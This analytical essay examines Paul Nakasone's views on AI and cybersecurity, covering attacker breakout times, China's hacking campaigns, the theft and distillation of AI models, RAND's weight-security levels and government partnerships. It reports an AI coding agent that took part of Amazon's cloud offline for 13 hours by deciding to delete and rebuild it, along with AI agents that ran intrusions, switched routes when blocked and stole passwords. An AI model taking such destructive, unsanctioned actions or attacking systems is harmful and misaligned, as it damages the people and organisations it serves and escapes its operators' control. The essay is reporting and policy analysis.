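The averages first rose, which CrowdStrike attributed largely to a flood of less skilled criminals. They then fell sharply before generative AI was widely available. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the end of that year the criminals' average had already dropped from over nine hours to 84 minutes. That is a fall of about 37% a year from 2018 to 2022. From 2022 to 2025 it fell by about 30% a year. So the trend did not speed up overall once attackers had chatbots, although the 40% drop in 2025 was larger than in either of the two years before it. (CrowdStrike describes the same drop as a 65% increase in speed.)

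CrowdStrike said in a press release that breakout time fell "as AI accelerated attacks" but did not estimate how much of the drop was due to AI. Adam Meyers, who heads the company's work on tracking attackers, gave CyberScoop other reasons: attackers were tricking people to reach accounts with wide privileges sooner, and were exploiting gaps between companies' cloud services, login systems and unmanaged devices. Attackers used no malware in 82% of the cases CrowdStrike detected. An intruder who logs in with a real administrator's password can move quickly without AI.

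AI probably did help attackers somewhat. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks in 2025 by groups that use AI, but that figure does not show how much AI contributed to each attack. According to Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, the company found that the groups used AI more to improve existing methods, such as phishing emails, than to invent new ones. One Russian espionage program had a language model built into it and was not noticeably more effective than ordinary malware. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had called the 27-second breakout "machine speed", but in September 2026 he said it was "human speed with better tools", according to Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*.

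The case that AI helps attackers is much stronger in 2026, because attackers began to let agents carry out intrusions. Columbus describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which one AI agent chose the tasks and another did them. When the defences blocked one route, the agent tried another within half a minute. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins. The attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. Meyers said human attackers type dozens of commands an hour while agents issue about 1,500, but that the agents still used weaknesses defenders already knew about.

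By late October, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many such intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the entire first half. In December, Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks the company tracks were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). "Assisted" could cover anything from a polished phishing email to a fully automated break-in, and CrowdStrike sells protection against both. But the examples are specific enough that I would not dismiss the trend as marketing.

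### Persistent defence

In February 2026 Nakasone called for a move from occasional reactions to persistent defence. He said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that organisations should improve their code and defences "not once, but all the time". He did not say whether AI favoured attackers or defenders. Persistent defence recalls persistent engagement, his doctrine at Cyber Command, and both assume that a defender who waits for the next attack will always be late. Unlike persistent engagement, which takes place in foreign networks, persistent defence is work that organisations such as hospitals and software companies do on their own systems.

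Constant repair would help with the five days and the six months, because there would be fewer unpatched flaws and more people looking for intruders. It would help less with the 29 minutes. Columbus reports the response times published by the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that AI agents attacked in September 2026. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount a first response and needed nine more hours to contain the intruders. Nearly all the delay came after detection, although a company with a night shift would respond faster than volunteers who had to gather in person.

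Software can disconnect a suspicious machine in seconds, before anyone has checked whether the suspicion is right. The experts Axios interviewed alongside Nakasone disagreed about how much to automate. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected AI agents to do most of the attacking and defending within five years, with few humans involved. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, warned against removing people completely, because organisations need to know who made a decision and why. Axios cited a report that an AI coding agent had taken part of Amazon's cloud service offline for 13 hours after deciding to delete and rebuild it. Nakasone's remarks to Axios do not settle how much a defender should automate, which is the hardest part of putting his advice into practice.

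### The defender's window

On 6 October 2026 Nakasone said that "there's a defender's window right now within AI". He reasoned that adversaries had not caught up and had not yet used AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure and the most sensitive organisations.

The phrase "defenders' window" had already appeared in an open letter that OpenAI published on 27 August with more than 100 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. According to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, the signatories argue that AI can find and fix flaws that have built up over many years, but that defenders are running out of time to use it before AI-enabled attacks become more common and complex. They ask organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses, governments to pay for protecting essential services that cannot afford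 it, and AI companies to provide access to models, funding and training.

Otto's report of Nakasone's speech links the phrase to a 1 October opinion article in *The Washington Post* on how government can work with private companies on AI and cybersecurity. Otto does not name the article's author, and the link alone is no evidence that Nakasone wrote it. Two weeks after the speech, OpenAI adopted the phrase in a policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which defines the window as a brief period in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". Nakasone was therefore using the language of a company that he helps to direct and that would profit if defenders hurried to buy AI. That is a reason to check the claim, which can be done to some extent.

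Other experts had predicted a period in which attackers would have the advantage. "We're going to have a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged, period," Mandia said in April 2026 at a Vanderbilt summit on modern conflict, according to Sabin (2026) in *Future of Cybersecurity*. He expected criminals to take open models, or get into commercial ones with stolen credentials, and train them to attack cheaply. The main argument for this view is that finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than patching it. If AI finds the same flaw for both sides on the same day, the attacker can use it that night, while the defender has to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing, and get thousands of customers to install it. Mandia now runs an AI security company, so he too has a commercial interest in the subject.

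The two claims could both be true. Defenders may have better tools, because the leading developers restrict their most capable hacking models to trusted users, but still lose ground because they cannot make repairs fast enough. OpenAI's paper mostly claims that there is still time to prepare before such capabilities become widely available, which could be true even if attackers are currently winning. Nakasone's claim that adversaries "haven't caught up" is stronger and easier to test.

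Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that allied intelligence agencies had warned in June that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. This supports the idea of a window, but a short one, and more than three months of it had passed when Nakasone spoke. OpenAI's test models had also broken into Hugging Face in July. AI models were therefore already capable of serious attacks, and the defenders' lead depended partly on developers keeping such models under control.

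By then there was evidence that attackers were catching up, at least in ordinary hacking. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike had counted 26 intrusions by AI agents in 30 days. The attacks on Argentine healthcare took place between May and August, although CrowdStrike published its account only after Nakasone's speech. Columbus reported that this account covers four attackers and names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in all four cases. The attackers were therefore using a commercial product, not a secret or restricted model. The threefold rise in intrusions by AI agents in the second half of the year is further evidence that attackers were catching up.

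Nakasone could reply that he was talking about the full use of AI against the most important targets, not a rise in everyday attacks. Mandia made a similar distinction, and thought that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from shutting off the power. But if hackers hold back out of fear, we can infer little from that about whether they have caught up technically.

The AI agents that CrowdStrike tracked were also exploiting known weaknesses, which defenders can look for and repair with existing methods. This is the best argument for Nakasone's optimism, but it is less reassuring for organisations that have neglected such work for years because they lack the staff. Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor at the NSA, said at the Vanderbilt summit that the shift would hit under-resourced sectors hardest and that they would need federal help. He was not sure that the agencies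 responsible, including "what is left at CISA", could produce a plan that Congress would fund.

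## China, the theft of AI models and the partnerships Nakasone proposes (2024 to 2026)

In March 2025 Nakasone told The Record that China had "eclipsed all of our adversaries" in the scope, scale and sophistication of its hacking. He described this as the major change he saw in six years at the NSA and Cyber Command, and he thought China had replaced Russia as America's main opponent. A month earlier he had warned a security conference that the United States was falling "increasingly behind", according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*.

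He bases his ranking mainly on two Chinese state campaigns. He regards Volt Typhoon, whose hackers got into American critical infrastructure, as preparation for a crisis, and Salt Typhoon, whose hackers got into telecom companies, as espionage.

### Volt Typhoon and the water in Littleton

Nakasone concluded that the Volt Typhoon hackers wanted the ability to "wreak havoc or spark a crisis" in some future period of tension, so that Washington would have to deal with failures at home. He ruled out spying as the motive because "there's no intelligence to gather from the water in the United States".

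His example was Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people outside Boston. He had spoken to the general manager of its electricity and water utility, which had just found Chinese hackers in its systems. He believed there were many more such break-ins that nobody had found. Energy Central's *China is hacking America's critical infrastructure*, a summary of a CBS News report, states that investigators found that Chinese hackers had gained access to hundreds of local utilities, and that those in Littleton could have changed the chemical controls and poisoned the water. "If they'll go after Littleton, every target is on the list," said Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor at the NSA.

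A town as small as Littleton has few secrets to steal, so the hack there supports Nakasone's reading. But the evidence only shows what the hackers could have done, and their purpose has to be inferred. They might have broken into every utility with weak passwords and decided later which ones mattered. Haugh's agreement is weak additional evidence, because he ran the same agency and probably relied on the same intelligence.

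Nakasone's doctrine suggests why such hackers would stay for years without doing any damage. In 2019 he described how a software update can cut off Cyber Command's access overnight, and these hackers face the same problem. To be able to shut off a pump during a crisis, they have to get in beforehand and keep checking that they still have access. They are also hard to spot if they use stolen passwords, because the utility's records show only an employee logging in.

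Nakasone was thinking of a crisis over Taiwan, and he feared miscalculation most. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American intelligence plane, which landed on Hainan Island, and the two governments negotiated for days before the crew went home. He thought social media would make calm negotiation much harder today. China's access to utilities would add to the danger, because if a city lost power during the talks, American leaders might have only hours to decide whether China had caused it.

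### Did Salt Typhoon use language models?

Salt Typhoon's targets included political figures, the Justice Department and the FBI. Nakasone thought the hackers wanted to learn whom the United States suspected of spying for China. He also suggested that they had used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to analyse what they collected and to identify and target specific people.

He gave no source for this. When the interviewer later asked what he had seen of adversaries using AI, he referred to *The Wall Street Journal* and other media. He said the hackers in the telecom companies were discovered in the year after he left government, so he was probably not drawing on official knowledge.

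The suggestion is plausible for some of the work. A spy who has an FBI official's number can use an ordinary database to find out whom the official calls. A language model is more useful for reading a million stolen text messages and picking out the few that mention an investigation.

Better evidence that Chinese state hackers use language models came later, in November 2025, when Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to break into organisations and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. The report was cited in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The campaign was close to what Nakasone described, but it does not confirm his claim about Salt Typhoon, because it was a different operation and took place months after he spoke.

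### A national strategy for AI

In the same interview Nakasone called for a national AI strategy covering data, energy, semiconductors and talent, but he set no targets or priorities. OpenAI has to buy or hire all four to build and run its models, so it would gain from a policy that made them cheaper or easier to find.

He was more specific about chips in March 2026, when he said the United States should not export its most advanced ones to adversaries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). Such export controls do not reduce America's own dependence on imported chips. On the same panel Keith Alexander, the first head of Cyber Command, warned that a blockade of Taiwan would cut off chip supplies and that "our nation would crumble". A speaker at Vanderbilt's 2026 summit raised a similar concern about the older chips in cars and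 medical devices. He said that dominating that market would give China leverage "just as powerful as a fleet of submarines", according to Vanderbilt University's *Inside Vanderbilt's Asness Summit* (2026).

Nakasone also wants intelligence agencies to use AI to understand China. He expects them to need fewer linguists, and he imagines a war game in which an AI system predicts what Xi Jinping would do, based on all of Xi's speeches and articles. Such a system would draw on more of the public record than any general in the game could. But Xi chooses his public words partly to influence foreigners, and there have been too few crises to test the predictions against.

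### DeepSeek and where the data goes

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, the day before the announcement of Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI shares with Oracle and SoftBank. Nakasone joked about the timing but got the order wrong, saying that R1 had come out two days after the Stargate announcement.

Nakasone said he did not use DeepSeek. He asked, "Where is the data being stored?" and wondered whether somebody might use it for purposes he did not want. He compared the problem to the one with TikTok.

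This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app. If a lawyer pastes a client's contract into it, the text goes to the company's servers in China, where the government can demand it. But DeepSeek also publishes its model weights. If the law firm downloads them and runs the model on its own server, the contract can stay there. A downloaded model can still have hidden flaws, write insecure code, or send data out if its user gives it internet access. Those risks don't depend on where DeepSeek stores its customers' data, and they call for testing and isolation.

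Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead, seems comfortable with the distinction. Its chief AI officer, Reid Novotny, said in April 2026 that it was building systems that could switch between models in case its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model", Sabin reported.

American AI companies have a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese models. In October 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised businesses to favour Western models for cybersecurity. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who replied that isolating data and controlling access matter more than a model's country of origin. *Global Times* is Chinese state media and has its own interest in the dispute, but the expert is right on the narrow question of where data goes.

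### Two ways to take a model

A rival can copy an American model's abilities without hacking, through distillation. A developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this in February 2026, according to testimony by Mahmood, who describes developers opening fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of such "industrial-scale" campaigns. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) points out that OpenAI's position is a little awkward because the company trained its own models on a great deal of public material without permission.

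Guarding a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because those doing it query the model through the same service that honest customers use. The developer has to recognise suspicious accounts and limit their queries.

Stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China had little motive to do this until recently, because it could try models online and similar ones would soon be free. He said Mythos changed that because Anthropic withheld it, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws, which a spy agency might value even more than the model.

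Nakasone has said very little in public since 2024 about how AI companies should protect their models from states, though he ought to be an authority on this threat. He warned AI companies about theft in 2023, while still at the NSA, and OpenAI gave the protection of its weights as a reason for appointing him. When the March 2025 interview turned to OpenAI's security, he talked about testing models before release. He may be saying more in private, and a director shouldn't describe his company's defences in detail, but he could say what standard he thinks OpenAI should meet without helping anyone steal its models.

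### What protecting the weights requires

RAND, a research institute, proposed such a standard in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The standard has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for easy targets |
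| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations |

The basic measures are to keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, and monitor those people closely. A developer aiming for SL5 would also limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Over a connection of one megabit a second, the theft would take about 93 days, which gives the company time to notice. But the owner of a popular model has to send answers to millions of customers, so it cannot make the connection that slow everywhere.

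Such limits don't stop someone from memorising a training method and taking it to a competitor. RAND (2026) has extended its framework to these "algorithmic secrets". Anthropic has said that people apply for its jobs under false identities. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

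OpenAI has tightened its security since Nakasone joined. According to SiliconANGLE, by July 2025 it was restricting secret projects to staff with specific permission, using fingerprint scans and keeping some systems off outside networks. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since hired from the CIA and put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security. Neither article says which RAND level the company has reached or whether any of these changes were Nakasone's idea.

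The outside assessments, mostly from 2025, are unfavourable. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said developers were not on track even to have the option of SL5. An essay in War on the Rocks cites a finding by the consultancy Gladstone AI that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

The same essay argues that the government should make security compulsory. Opponents reply that AI companies already have good reasons to protect their most valuable property, and that export controls will slow China anyway. But if someone steals a model, the company loses sales, while the country might face an enemy armed with it. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security, especially if improving it would delay a product.

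By late 2026 the argument had moved towards government responsibility for lab security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, call it a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Government involvement can create risks too. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that when companies develop AI alongside nuclear weapons laboratories, a hacker looking for commercial secrets might also find nuclear ones. Nakasone does not appear to have said publicly whether he would make security standards compulsory.

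### "Radical partnerships"

His general remedy is what he calls "radical partnerships" between government, companies and universities. The government has intelligence, companies control most of the networks, and academics have expertise that he thinks nobody is using properly.

The NSA, telecom companies and university researchers can together do work that none of them could do alone. Suppose the NSA learns from a foreign source that hackers are renting certain servers. It gives the addresses to telecom companies, which search their records and find three customers whose machines have been contacting those servers. The companies remove the intruders and send the NSA a sample of the hackers' tools. University researchers then work out how the tools function and publish a way to detect them.

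According to Defense One (2024), Nakasone traced the approach to 2020, when the NSA watched for foreign attempts to get information about companies' Covid vaccines. The idea is sensible and fairly familiar. It was the principle behind the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center that he ran at the NSA, and he has not explained what makes the new version radical.

It also depends on agencies he believes are getting weaker. In March 2026 he said the government had "lost ground" in its outreach to companies, and he named CISA and the Collaboration Center, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026). For a utility like Littleton's, a warning from the NSA is useful only if somebody there has the time and skill to act on it, and sharing intelligence does not pay that person's salary.

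Alexander wanted the law to require companies to report intrusions to CISA. Nakasone was warier of legislation, at least on when to retaliate, arguing that fixed red lines would show adversaries how far they could go. Asked what level of cyberattack should bring a military response, he said "whatever the President says it is".

### The Vanderbilt institute

Nakasone's own attempt at such a partnership is Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, which he has directed since its launch in September 2024. The university had already signed a five-year education agreement with the NSA in 2022, while he led the agency, according to Vanderbilt.

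The institute's best-known research is the release, by its Wicked Problems Lab, of documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The project fits Nakasone's model well, because academics published material that officials and social media firms could then use.

Through its teaching, the institute aims to prepare students for national security careers. In November 2026 it launched a contest in which undergraduate teams plan how soldiers, drones and autonomous systems could carry out a mission together. Vanderbilt University's *Institute of National Security* says the teams will compete for $20,000 in prizes and a chance to defend their plans before experts at the 2027 summit.

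The annual summit brings officials, executives and academics to Nashville. The 2025 meeting was about AI and national security and filled the hall for the first time, according to Vanderbilt University's *Leaders gather at Vanderbilt to address national security implications of AI* (2025). The summit also includes views that differ from Nakasone's. In 2026 Lori Reynolds, a retired Marine general, said there that his doctrine of persistent engagement was "insufficient by itself" now that AI gives the military more sophisticated opponents. It is hard to tell whether the meetings have improved defences.

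### The NSA's reorganisation and its ageing workforce

In September 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was creating five organisations, each under a "mission director", for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Two of these match Nakasone's main concerns. On 6 October he called the change "probably necessary" and said it was hard to imagine the agency staying the same in such a different world. He was less sure of the execution, saying, according to Otto, "I think it's how you implement the change."

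Nakasone was also worried about staffing. He said the government's national security workers were 47 on average, with half over 50, only 10% under 30 and 13.5% able to retire immediately. On those figures, the NSA may struggle to staff an AI organisation, however well designed. He wanted the government to show that it valued public service, and objected to the idea that officials "can't get jobs on the outside".

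AI companies are among the employers hiring people from the intelligence agencies, whose loss of talent Nakasone regrets. OpenAI is one of them, and Nakasone, a former official, sits on its board. The partnerships he proposes would give the government access to some of that expertise again, but would also make it more dependent on the companies.

### Who checks the partners?

The main objection to such partnerships is that they weaken independent oversight. The NSA now tests commercial models for dangerous hacking ability and also wants to use them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, that would allow it to use their AI on classified networks, according to an article in Just Security. The same article describes a presidential memorandum that would let authorised companies carry out cyber operations under federal control.

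The NSA might someday want a new OpenAI model for operations against China while the company's safety committee has doubts about it. Nakasone sits on that committee and used to run the NSA, and OpenAI would want the contract. He might ask better questions than anyone else on the committee, but much of the evidence would be secret, so outsiders could not tell whether he had.

Nakasone came closest to replying in March 2026, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He said the label was wrong and that the country needed Anthropic, OpenAI and the other large developers "to be partnering with our government", according to Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI had just made its own deal with the Pentagon and might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion, so he was not simply arguing for his company's interest.

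On surveillance, Nakasone said the government's use of AI must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders. He thought Americans were inclined to see government surveillance as bad, and he asked them to trust that the NSA acts "by the letter of the law". That does not answer the objection that the public has no independent way to check. He came closer to answering it when he said lawmakers should start thinking about how to monitor military AI, but he did not propose a method. He also did not say what a board member in his position should do if the NSA wanted a model that the safety committee would rather hold back.
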